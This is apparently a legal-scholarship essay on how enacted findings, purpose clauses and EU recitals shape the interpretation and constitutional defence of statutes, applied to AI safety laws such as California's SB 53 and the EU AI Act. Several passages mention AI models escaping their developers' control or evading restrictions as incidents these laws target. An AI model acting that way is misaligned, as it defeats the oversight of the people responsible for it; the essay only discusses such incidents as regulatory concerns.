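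If a statute is meant "to prevent the misuse of AI", Cline makes it more likely that a court would accept the argument of the company whose model escaped its control. "Dangerous incident" seems to cover an escape, just as "age" seemed to cover being 45. But a court that followed Cline might limit the phrase to incidents of misuse, because misuse is the only danger the legislature described.

### King: aims that kept a statute working

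The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to have health insurance and gave tax credits to people who would struggle to afford it. People could buy insurance on an exchange, an online marketplace run by their state or, if the state declined, by the federal government. The provision on credits referred to insurance bought through "an Exchange established by the State". Thirty-four states had not set up their own exchanges, so opponents of the law argued that nobody in those states could receive credits.

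In his opinion in King v. Burwell (2015), Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Affordable Care Act as a whole and used its findings to explain how its parts were supposed to work together. Congress had found that, without a requirement to buy insurance, many people would wait to buy it until they needed care. Insurers would be left with sicker customers and would raise their prices, more healthy people would drop out, and the market could collapse in what economists call a death spiral. The requirement was meant to prevent this by bringing healthy people in, but it would not work for many people on low incomes without tax credits.

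Roberts then turned to the operative provisions. Under the challengers' reading, federal exchanges would have no "qualified individuals" as customers, although other provisions were written as if every exchange had some. He concluded from this and similar problems that the phrase was ambiguous in context, even if it looked plain on its own.

In King v. Burwell (2015), the Supreme Court relied on the aims of the Affordable Care Act to resolve an ambiguity about whether insurance tax credits were available in states that used the federal exchange. The challengers' reading would probably have caused insurance markets to collapse in most states, an outcome Congress had designed the act to avoid. Chief Justice Roberts, quoting a 1973 case, wrote, "We cannot interpret federal statutes to negate their own stated purposes." The credits remained available in every state.

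Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that judges must determine a law's purposes mainly from its text. Shobe finds this curious because the findings Roberts cited were part of that text.

Congress seems to have written those findings largely to defend its constitutional power to impose the insurance requirement, which they begin by describing as "commercial and economic in nature". But five years later the Court used them to help decide a question about tax credits. They were useful because they explained a mechanism step by step, which let the Court work out what would happen under each reading. A bare statement that the act aimed to improve health care would have helped much less. Similarly, a finding that AI "may pose catastrophic risks" is less useful to a judge than one that explains how a model could evade its developer's control and why early reports would help officials respond.

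### How common these provisions are

Shobe counted the federal laws from 1985 to 2011 that contained provisions explaining the legislation. He searched the Statutes at Large, the official volumes that print federal laws as Congress passed them, for the words "finding" and "purpose" and discarded the irrelevant results.

| Federal laws, 1985 to 2011 | Total | With findings, purposes or both | Share |
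|---|---|---|---|
| All laws | 6,680 | 1,411 | 21% |
| Laws of twenty pages or more | 751 | 476 | 63% |

Findings were more common than purposes. Shobe's yearly figures add up to 1,193 laws with findings and 760 with purposes, so more than 500 had both. He saw no clear trend over time, except that the numbers were higher in years when Congress passed more pages of legislation.

The totals probably understate how much federal law comes with an official explanation. Shobe left out "sense of Congress" provisions and statements of policy, and a word search can miss a purpose that has no label. Many short laws also amend older statutes that already have findings. But the totals don't measure whether any of this text had an effect.

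Shobe did not measure judicial use in the same way, but he concluded from cases he collected that courts cite findings and purposes fairly regularly when deciding whether a statute is constitutional, and surprisingly little when interpreting one. When judges do cite them to interpret a statute, they often treat the enacted text as if it were legislative history. They may quote a committee report at length and add the enacted purpose as support, although Congress voted on the purpose, not the report. Justice Scalia complained about this in Samantar v. Yousuf (2010), where the majority had searched the legislative history for a purpose that appeared in the statute itself.

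Sometimes a majority does not mention the purpose. In Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper (2012), a pilot sued under the Privacy Act for the distress he suffered when federal agencies shared his medical information. The act allowed him to recover "actual damages", a phrase the Court accepted was ambiguous. One of the act's stated purposes was to make agencies liable for "any damages" from wilful or intentional violations, which supported including distress. The majority ruled against the pilot without discussing that purpose, relying instead on a presumption that Congress gives up the government's immunity from lawsuits only when it does so clearly.

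In Arlington Central School District v. Murphy (2006), parents who had won a special education case wanted the school district to pay for their expert consultant. The statute let them recover "costs". The Court considered one of the statute's enacted purposes too broad to help and applied a presumption that Congress must give states clear notice of any conditions attached to federal money.

In both cases the operative words were ambiguous, yet the prefatory text did not determine their meaning. A developer facing criminal penalties under an AI statute could try the same approach, invoking the presumption that people should have clear notice of what the law makes a crime. A finding about mass casualties might not overcome that presumption.

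### Do enacted purposes bind the courts?

Stack argues that courts should give enacted purposes more weight than the working rule allows. He proposes an "enacted purposes canon" (a canon is a standard principle for interpreting statutes), under which courts would reject any reading that contradicts a statute's enacted purposes or would probably thwart them in practice. Judges would apply the canon while still deciding whether the words are ambiguous. Under the conventional approach, they consider purpose only after finding ambiguity. Shobe similarly argues that a judge cannot know that one part of a statute is clear without reading the rest, including the findings.

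Stack's main argument uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A rule against sleeping in a railway station applies to a commuter who dozes off while waiting for a train. If the rule began with its reason, to stop people from living in the station or treating it as a hotel, removing the commuter would make little sense. Adding the reason changes the rule, so a judge who ignores a purpose clause applies a different law from the one the legislature passed.

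Stack supports this with evidence that legislators take such clauses seriously. In 1973, for example, Representative John Breaux proposed that the Endangered Species Act's section on findings and purposes mention encouraging states to develop conservation programmes, and the House committee considering the bill voted to add the words. Stack also expects his canon to weaken special interests. A lobbyist may win a favour in a detailed provision, but the purpose clause usually describes a public benefit, and a court that reads the provision in light of that purpose will sometimes interpret the favour more narrowly.

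Stack says the Supreme Court has relied on enacted purposes scores of times, usually without announcing a principle. His examples include opinions by justices with very different approaches. In Alabama Department of Revenue v. CSX Transportation (2015), Justice Scalia used a railroad law's stated purposes to decide that a railroad claiming tax discrimination could compare itself with trucking companies. Stack's account is compatible with Shobe's finding that courts rarely use such text, because scores of decisions over many decades are a small part of the Court's work. Neither scholar measured how often a purpose clause changed the result.

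The opposition comes mainly from textualists, who give priority to the ordinary meaning of the enacted words. Judge Frank Easterbrook argued that a legislature chooses how far to pursue a goal as well as which goal to pursue. In the Lake Boat Rental Act, the six-metre limit might be a concession to win votes from members who represented the owners of larger boats. A court that extended the act to prevent more drownings would then undo that compromise. John Manning, another textualist, added that legislators cannot make reliable compromises if judges may later put a statute's general purpose ahead of its details. Scalia and his co-author Bryan Garner doubted that anybody would vote against an otherwise welcome bill because of its purpose clause, so the clause is weak evidence of what the members agreed to.

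Stack replies that most of these objections concern purposes that judges infer, whereas an enacted purpose is part of the bargain legislators made. His version of the canon excludes readings that would defeat the purpose, but does not require the reading that would advance it most. In the boat law, it would rule out a definition of "passenger" that leaves rowers without life jackets, but it would not extend the act to seven-metre boats.

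This answers Easterbrook reasonably well, but it is less convincing when a statute has several purposes that conflict. In Johnson v. Robison (1974), a conscientious objector who had done civilian service claimed education benefits under a law for veterans. He fit one of the law's stated purposes, which was to help deserving young people who could not otherwise afford higher education. Others were to make military service more attractive and to help people readjust after active duty. The Court gave more weight to the military purposes and rejected his claim. That was a sensible reading of a veterans' law, but the Court could not tell from the list of purposes alone which one should prevail.

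California's SB 53 could lead to the same kind of argument, because its findings cite both the potential benefits of AI and the risk of catastrophe. A prosecutor could cite the danger to support a broad reading of a reporting duty, and a developer could cite the benefits to support a narrow one. Stack's canon would exclude only a reading extreme enough to defeat one of these aims, and most real disputes would involve less extreme readings.

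The Supreme Court was still divided over such questions in 2025. In Stanley v. City of Sanford, a retired firefighter with Parkinson's disease sued under the ADA after the city reduced its support for her health insurance. The provision protects a "qualified individual", someone who can do the job that person "holds or desires", and she no longer held or wanted one. She argued that a ruling in her favour would serve the act's goal of ending disability discrimination. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, held that the text controlled. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in dissent, accused the majority of disregarding Congress's aims. The result follows the traditional rule that a broad aim does not enlarge a specific definition.

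### Findings outside the code

Lawyers usually look up federal statutes in the United States Code, which arranges them by subject. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, a nonpartisan office in Congress, decides where each new provision goes. It commonly moves findings and purposes from the main text into notes beneath a section, where they can look like the editors' comments. Occasionally it omits them, as it did with some of the findings in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001.

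Moving a finding into a note does not change its legal force. The Office explains that a provision in a note is as valid as one in the main text, and the full law remains in the Statutes at Large. But people are less likely to see a finding there. Shobe suggests this may be one reason courts and scholars have paid findings so little attention, though he does not test the idea. It cannot explain every case. In Cooper, the purpose that the majority passed over was in a note, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor discussed it in her dissent, so the majority can hardly have missed it.

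In California, the bill determines which sections go into a code. SB 53 has its findings in Section 1, outside the Business and Professions Code, so a California court would have to decide how much weight to give them. The federal cases would not bind that court, because state courts have final authority over the meaning of state statutes, but California's rule is much the same. In People v. Canty (2004), the California Supreme Court considered the uncodified purposes of a ballot measure that offered some drug offenders treatment instead of prison. It held that such statements do not confer powers, determine rights or enlarge the scope of a law, though courts may use them to interpret it.

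Finding (j) could therefore help a California prosecutor against the gang that attacked a hospital network with a single instruction to a model, but not against the gang that directed every step. The finding would have the same force if the legislature had codified it. Codifying it would mainly help people who read the chapter without a lawyer, such as an engineer at an AI company deciding whether to report an incident.

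## Findings as evidence when a statute is challenged under the US Constitution

When a company asks a court to strike down a statute, the court has to decide whether the legislature had the power to pass it and a good enough reason to do so, even if its meaning is clear. Trials are much better suited to establishing what happened between two parties than to establishing broader facts, such as whether cable companies threaten the survival of local television. Legislatures hold hearings on such subjects, and they write findings partly so that government lawyers can cite them if the statute is challenged.

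An AI statute could face four main challenges. A developer might argue that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. If the statute is federal, the developer might argue that Congress had no power to pass it, because the Constitution gives Congress only a limited list of powers. State legislatures don't depend on that list, but a state law may be invalid if it burdens interstate commerce too heavily or conflicts with federal law.

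### What findings have achieved in the Supreme Court

In 1992, Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. It found that cable companies would otherwise drop many stations, which would lose advertising revenue and might close. When the cable industry sued, the leading opinion in Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC (1994) stated that courts owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions, since lawmakers often have to act before the evidence is complete. But Congress still had to draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, and the government had not shown how many stations were in real financial trouble. The Court sent the case back, and the parties spent eighteen months gathering more evidence. In 1997, five justices upheld the law, asking only whether Congress's prediction was reasonable on the evidence, not whether it was correct.

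A finding carried more weight in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010). Congress had made it a crime to give foreign terrorist groups "material support", including training and expert advice, and had found that these groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution assists that conduct. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. Six justices relied on the finding and on a State Department official's sworn statement to uphold the ban, even though it restricted speech about peaceful methods. They held that when the government tries to prevent harm in foreign affairs and national security, it need not prove every step by which the support would lead to harm. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the finding too general to show how lessons in peaceful advocacy would lead to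 violence.

A state legislature could not count on the same deference, because foreign affairs and national security are mainly federal responsibilities.

Findings can also be wrong. In Gonzales v. Carhart (2007), the Court considered a federal ban on one method of abortion. Congress had found that no medical school taught the method, but some did. It had also found a medical consensus that the method was never necessary, but doctors had testified that it sometimes was. The Court would not defer uncritically to these findings, because judges must review the facts independently when constitutional rights are at stake. It still upheld the ban, because legislatures have wide discretion where doctors and scientists disagree. Congress could therefore have acknowledged the disagreement without weakening its case. Likewise, a legislature that found an AI catastrophe "certain" would be claiming more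 than it needed to, and a challenger could easily attack that finding.

In United States v. Morrison (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue for damages, despite extensive findings by Congress. The case began when a student sued two football players who she said had raped her. After four years of hearings, Congress had concluded that such violence keeps people from travelling and working, and so affects interstate commerce. Five justices held that findings alone cannot bring a subject within Congress's power. They reasoned that if Congress could regulate violent crime because of its eventual effects on the economy, it could regulate almost anything. A federal AI statute should have much less difficulty, because training and selling models is itself an economic activity. A short finding about the national market would probably be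 enough.

Courts sometimes uphold a statute that has no findings. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The law had no findings section, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in TikTok v. Garland (2025). The company's lawyers objected that no one had shown that China had used TikTok to collect Americans' data. The Court answered that the government could act on a reasonable inference about what China might do, and it found evidence for that inference in the record outside the statute.

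Findings may even help the challenger. Vermont restricted the sale of prescription records to drug companies, and its legislature found that the "marketplace for ideas" about medicines was often one-sided. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court treated the findings as proof that Vermont wanted to weaken the drug companies' message and struck down the restriction. An AI statute would run the same risk if the legislature found that the public hears too much optimism from AI companies and should hear more about the dangers.

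### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship, and companies share much of this protection. Courts let governments require many ordinary disclosures, such as lists of ingredients, but disagree about how far this power extends. The outcome of a case often depends on which of three standards the court applies.

| Standard | When courts usually apply it | What the government must show |
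|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going much further than necessary |
| The Zauderer test, from a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, without undue burden |

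Suppose the Lake Boat Rental Act required owners to post the number of people who had drowned while using their boats. That number is a fact about the business, so an owner would have trouble getting a court to apply strict scrutiny. A court would be much more likely to apply it if the act instead required each owner to publish an essay on whether boating is worth the risk.

AI safety laws impose both kinds of duty. A developer reports a fact about its own operations when it discloses that a model escaped its control, but it makes a prediction on which experts disagree when it publishes an assessment of how likely its next model is to cause mass casualties. The framework that California's SB 53 requires falls somewhere between the two, because it describes the company's own practices but has to cover a danger the company may not believe exists.

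As of mid-November 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a frontier AI safety statute is constitutional. The closest decisions concern climate reports and training data.

### The climate ruling

In Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez, decided on 9 November 2026, business groups challenged two California climate laws. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated the laws' requirements differently depending on what companies had to report, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). SB 253, which is unrelated to SB 53, requires large companies to disclose greenhouse gas emissions. The court allowed the state to require figures for emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. It classed these figures as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and compared them to "product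 warnings in capital markets". But it ruled that the duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers probably fails strict scrutiny, because those emissions are too remote from the company's own business.

The other law, SB 261, required companies to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. The court found the whole law probably unconstitutional. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected that companies would have to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Companies would also have to say how climate change should influence their strategy, which the court considered a value judgment on a politically contested subject.

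Frontier developers could use this part of the ruling to challenge a duty to publish risk assessments. Such assessments are also predictive, and the public argument over AI catastrophe is at least as heated as the one over corporate climate strategy. In NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit also ruled that California probably could not require online businesses to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content, even though those reports went to the state and not to the public. A duty to report only to officials could therefore be struck down too.

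A state defending an AI law would have good replies. SB 261 required companies to report how the outside world might harm them. An AI risk assessment covers how a company's own product might harm other people, so it is much more like a product warning. The children's privacy law in NetChoice required companies to judge whether other people's speech was harmful, but testing whether a model gives usable help with a pathogen involves no such judgment about public debate. Much of an assessment also consists of facts, such as which tests the company ran and what the model did in them.

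I think a court would probably accept a duty to publish test results more readily than a duty to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

A drafter who also wants the estimate could put it in a separate section, so that the rest of the statute survives if a court strikes that section down. The Ninth Circuit left the lower court to decide whether SB 253 can stand without its requirement to disclose suppliers' emissions. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) points out that the law has an express severability clause, under which courts are to keep the valid parts.

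Sanchez is a preliminary ruling about which side is likely to win, and the losing parties could still seek a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court. The judges were also divided, and Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253. In his view, emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. Under that reasoning, even a duty to report AI incidents could face strict scrutiny.

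### Rulings on AI and online safety

The main AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He also wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a company must show that it is likely to win to have a law suspended before trial.

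xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of the company's position and cited the court's recent decisions on climate and drug-price disclosures, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. A victory for California would help the defenders of frontier AI laws, but only up to a point. A summary of training data describes what a company has already done, so it resembles the emissions figures that survived more than the risk reports that did not.

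Laws on political speech have fared worse. In September 2026, a former legislator and his political committee won an order from Judge Susan Watters barring Montana from enforcing its law on AI-generated images of election candidates against them. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) reports that she thought the law would probably violate their First Amendment rights. She protected only the plaintiffs because the Supreme Court has restricted orders that block a law for everyone. The case is of little help in judging safety frameworks, which concern a company's product and not an election, but a similar order against a frontier AI law might free one developer from a duty that its competitors still had to meet.

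### Evidence of a catastrophe that has not happened

A finding of catastrophic risk is useful mainly as evidence that the legislature had this risk in mind, since courts are unlikely to doubt that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. In Kennedy v. Bremerton School District (2022), the Supreme Court repeated that a government's justification for interfering with First Amendment rights must be genuine, not invented after the lawsuit began. If an AI statute refers only to "transparency" and "innovation", a developer could argue that the state thought of catastrophe later. A dated finding that mentions engineered pathogens and loss of control would rebut that argument.

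The harder task is to show that the danger is real and that the law would reduce it. Under intermediate scrutiny, Turner and TikTok allow the government to rely on a reasonable prediction. Strict scrutiny requires much stronger proof. California defended its ban on selling violent video games to children by arguing that its legislature could predict the harm from competing studies. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Court rejected that argument because Turner had applied a lower standard. California bore the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous proof was not enough.

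Under that rule, a finding that AI "may" cause a catastrophe could be honest and still not be enough to uphold a law, because "may" means the harm is uncertain.

In the climate ruling, the Ninth Circuit credited studies finding that mandatory reporting reduced companies' own emissions by about 7% to 8%. It found no comparable evidence for reporting suppliers' emissions. It also rejected California's claim that the law would prevent misleading advertising, because the record did not show that companies that discussed climate change routinely misled people.

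Nobody can run a comparable study of AI catastrophes, but a legislature can gather test results on cyberattacks, cases in which models evaded restrictions, and other evidence about the steps that might lead to one. It can also claim a more modest benefit for incident reports than preventing a catastrophe, which is hard to prove. Officials who receive the reports will plainly know more about incidents than officials who do not. SB 53's finding (o) points a court towards evidence of this kind by citing an expert report and legislative testimony, but that evidence must still support the particular duty in dispute.

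Strict scrutiny is another difficulty for disclosure laws. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that California could have reduced emissions by regulating them directly, without forcing anyone to speak. A developer could similarly argue that a state worried about catastrophe should require safeguards instead of reports. Legislators often choose disclosure because it burdens companies less, but a duty to secure a model may be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a duty to report its dangers.

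Finally, the legislature should state the finding as its own and not require developers to repeat it. When the Ninth Circuit allowed the emissions figures, it stressed that no company had to endorse the state's views on climate policy. A statute that made every developer print "frontier AI may pose catastrophic risks" on its website would turn the finding into compelled speech.

### Interstate commerce

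A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California safety rule affects people in every state. That effect alone does not make the rule invalid. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers it affected were outside California. In the climate litigation, the trial judge dismissed the claim that California was regulating beyond its borders, according to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*.

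Some judges still compare a law's burden on interstate commerce with its local benefits. A finding that a pathogen or an attack on the power grid could kill the state's own residents would help show a local benefit more clearly than a reference to "humanity" alone. A finding that the law will give local AI companies an advantage over outsiders would put the law at risk, because courts usually strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state business.

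### How federal purposes can displace state law

Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can expressly displace state laws in a statute. If it doesn't, Killion explains, courts presume that Congress left state law in place, but they still check whether the two laws conflict. They find a conflict when nobody can obey both laws, or when the state law stands in the way of what the Supreme Court, in Hines v. Davidowitz (1941), called the "full purposes and objectives of Congress".

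Suppose Congress passed an AI statute with no preemption clause that gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while New York kept its limit of 72 hours. A company could obey both by reporting within 72 hours. But if the federal purpose clause read "to give developers a single national set of reporting duties", the company could argue that New York's shorter deadline defeated the federal law's purpose. If the clause instead read "to ensure that officials learn promptly of dangerous incidents", with the same 15-day duty, New York's rule would serve the federal purpose.

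The Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in Geier v. American Honda (2000). A driver injured in a car without an airbag sued the manufacturer under local law. Federal safety rules let manufacturers choose among several protective devices, because the Department of Transportation wanted a mix of devices introduced gradually. Five justices held that a legal duty to install airbags would obstruct that plan.

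Broad purposes don't always have this effect. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act partly to promote nuclear power, but California later stopped new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. In Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission (1983), the Court upheld California's law, observing that Congress had not meant to promote nuclear power "at all costs". A federal AI statute that aimed to promote innovation "consistent with public safety" would likewise leave the states more room than one that aimed to promote it without qualification.

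California's purpose also mattered in that case. Only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, so a state ban based on safety would have been invalid. The Court accepted California's explanation that it was worried about the cost of plants that might have to close when their waste had nowhere to go. If Congress ever reserved frontier AI safety to the federal government in the same way, a finding of catastrophic risk would count against a state law, though it would help the state defend that law under the First Amendment.

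Some judges distrust this approach. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), Justice Thomas objected that courts were displacing state laws based on broad federal policies that were not in the text of any statute. An enacted purpose clause partly answers his objection, because Congress voted on it. Executive branch policy does not have the same standing. In November 2026, the Justice Department announced a task force on "super intelligence" that will coordinate its civil lawsuits in the field and advise on promoting innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. That policy may influence which state laws the department challenges, but only valid federal law can displace them.

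The draft Great American AI Act would rely on an express preemption clause, so its purposes would matter mainly for interpreting the words "specifically regulating". Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. He cites National Meat Association v. Harris (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that California could not avoid federal control of slaughterhouses by framing a rule about their operations as a ban on selling meat. A state probably could not save a law on AI development by giving it a purpose clause about consumer protection. But a finding about the dangers of training frontier models would make it easier for a company to show that the law regulates development and is therefore preempted.

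## What recitals do in European Union law

Congress could pass the TikTok law without any findings, but European Union law requires every legal act to state its reasons. This requirement is in Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties. The legislature gives its reasons in the recitals. The AI Act has 180 recitals and 113 articles.

### The duty to give reasons

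A law's stated reasons help people understand why it applies to them and help judges decide whether it is valid. A court may annul an act that lacks adequate reasons. In Commission v Council (1987), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled two regulations on tariffs for developing countries, partly because the Council had cited only "the Treaty" as the source of its power, without naming an article.

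The standard for general legislation is not demanding. Since Beus (1968), the Court has accepted recitals that describe the overall situation and the aims of an act without defending every technical choice. A single sentence about serious risks from advanced models would therefore probably have satisfied Article 296. Recital 110 of the AI Act goes further by listing weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

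The *Joint Practical Guide* asks drafters to use recitals to give concise reasons for the main articles without copying them, and it bans commands in recitals. In practice, drafters write "shall" in articles and "should" in recitals, so many recitals look like mild commands. Recital 76 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, states that the largest platforms "should therefore bear the highest standard of due diligence obligations". That sentence is not binding, and the platforms' duties come from Articles 34 to 43.

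### What a recital can and cannot change

The Court of Justice set limits on the use of recitals in three agricultural cases. In Casa Fleischhandels (1989), it held that a recital may help explain what a rule means but cannot itself be a rule. In Nilsson (1998), it held that a preamble has no binding force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from an act's articles. In Deutsches Milch-Kontor (2005), it added that nobody can use a recital to interpret an article in a way "clearly contrary" to its wording.

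Suppose the Lake Boat Rental Act were an EU regulation:

- If a recital mentioned that boats should carry a lifebuoy, but no article required one, an owner could leave it out (Casa Fleischhandels).
- If a recital observed that strong swimmers rarely drown, an owner would still have to give them life jackets (Nilsson).
- If a recital described seven-metre boats as equally dangerous, the six-metre limit would still exclude them (Deutsches Milch-Kontor).
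- If a recital explained that rowers drown as often as anyone else, a court could use it to decide that a rower is a "passenger".

These results are close to the American ones, and the main difference is how judges reach them. In CILFIT (1982), the Court of Justice said that judges must read each provision in its context and in light of the aims of EU law. It also noted that EU legislation has several equally authoritative language versions, so the wording of one may not be decisive. A European court can therefore consult the recitals while deciding whether an article is ambiguous, which is roughly what Stack wants American judges to do with enacted purposes.

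### The credit score case

A recital helped widen a legal right in SCHUFA Holding (2023). A lender in Germany refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a "decision" based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision.

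The GDPR does not define "decision", but Recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure" that evaluates a person, and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice cited the recital and concluded that the word was broad enough to cover a credit score itself, if the lender relied heavily on it.

The Court relied only partly on the recital. It also worried that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in the law, since a lender usually can't explain how an agency arrived at a score. The recital's reference to a "measure" probably helped the Court more than its example, which fits the lender's refusal at least as well as the agency's calculation. The reference made it harder to argue that a number cannot be a decision.

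Recital 71 also mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but Article 22 does not list one among its safeguards. The Court recognised such a right in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025) and based it on Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Casa Fleischhandels, the recital could not have created the right on its own.

### Recitals in defence of an act

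The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it power, so recitals also help show that a law falls within that power, much as findings do in American constitutional cases. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to improve the internal market.

A recital cannot bring a law within this power if the law's articles fall outside it. In Germany v Parliament and Council (2000), the EU defended a directive banning tobacco advertising as a way to remove obstacles to trade, which was also the reason given in the recitals. The Court of Justice annulled the directive because it could not see how banning advertisements on posters, parasols and ashtrays would help anyone trade across borders. As in Morrison, the legislature's explanation did not bring the subject within its powers.

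Recital 110 helps to show that the AI Act is proportionate, meaning that its burdens suit its aims and go no further than necessary. It does little to show that the EU had power to pass the act, because a danger of engineered pandemics is not in itself an obstacle to trade. Other recitals justify that power by describing how differing national rules could divide the market.

### The Digital Services Act judgments

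Nobody appears to have tested Recital 110 in court, but two retailers have challenged similar provisions of the Digital Services Act. That act applies its strictest duties to "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Providers of these platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The retailers sued in the General Court, the EU's lower court, after the European Commission designated their websites as very large online platforms in April 2023.

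Zalando, which sells fashion and beauty products, lost its case in September 2025. It argued that only its programme for outside sellers counted as an online platform, according to eucrim's *Case T-348/23*. The judges counted all 83.3 million users, partly because shoppers often cannot tell who is selling an item until checkout, Courthouse News reported. Zalando also argued that the rules for counting users were too vague to be valid. The judges replied that some uncertainty was unavoidable and did not make the law unlawful, because the concept of an active user had to work for social networks as well as shops.

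Amazon's case went further into the meaning of systemic risk. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission*, which the General Court decided in November 2025, the company accepted that its store exceeded the threshold, since it had published the figures itself. But it argued that the threshold was unlawful because it imposed heavy duties on marketplaces that posed no systemic risk. Amazon reasoned that banks can pose such a risk because they do business with one another, so the failure of one may spread. It argued that online marketplaces are independent of one another, so they do not form a system and cannot create risks to one.

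The Digital Services Act does not define systemic risk, as Carey (2025) notes in *Regulating Uncertainty*. Its purpose clause, Article 1, refers to a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment", which does little to clarify the term. The General Court relied on the recitals instead. According to recital 76, very large platforms may cause "societal risks, different in scope and impact" from those of smaller ones. The judges concluded that the act is meant to reduce risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, so it did not matter whether marketplaces formed a system.

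This was a strong use of a recital because it fixed the meaning of a central term in the operative provisions. It was also within the limits set by Deutsches Milch-Kontor, since nothing in Article 34 requires the platforms to be connected. The judges also referred to Recitals 12, 13, 69, 70, 75 and 95 in their reasoning.

The judges then agreed that audits, design changes and other duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, a right under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But in deciding whether the interference was justified, they gave the legislature wide discretion over complex economic and social choices, and asked only whether its measure was "manifestly inappropriate". Amazon therefore could not win merely by showing that a less restrictive law was possible.

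Some of the supporting evidence came from Amazon's advertising terms, which banned political campaigns, misleading content and pictures of children in dangerous situations. The bans suggested that advertisers might otherwise submit such material. Amazon said that it checked its store effectively and that illegal products were more common on small marketplaces. The General Court answered that good checks in the past did not rule out exposing large numbers of people to illegal content in future.

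If a frontier developer challenged the AI Act on the same ground, arguing that no model had yet caused a catastrophe, it could expect a similar answer. European judges would probably accept a reasonable prediction, as the US Supreme Court did in Turner. They would be stricter if the law seriously interfered with a more sensitive right. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a directive requiring phone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications, even though the directive's recitals cited the fight against terrorism.

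#### What the Amazon judgment left open

Two legal scholars disagree about how much the Amazon judgment decided. Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, welcomes it as a break with financial regulation, where connections between institutions are central to the idea of systemic risk. He thinks such connections now matter only if they increase the scale or impact of a harm. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, defends his earlier comparison with banking law. He accepts that interconnection is not part of the definition, but argues that the two regimes still work alike because both single out large actors, require precautions before harm occurs and give lawmakers wide discretion. The two scholars mostly address different questions, since a law can use the methods of banking supervision without adopting its definition of risk.

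Palumbo and Stanescu also disagree about whether the list of systemic risks in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act is complete. The article requires assessments to "include" the listed risks, which suggests there may be others. Palumbo infers from several passages in the judgment that the list is closed, and observes that the judges did not use the word "include" when they set it out. But in the English text they used it for every group of risks. Stanescu's more cautious view, that the question remains undecided, is easier to defend.

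The Court of Justice may still revise both rulings. Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). Its six grounds of appeal include its claims that it is not an online platform and that the General Court reversed the burden of proof (MLex, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*, 2026). Amazon has also appealed (MLex, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*).

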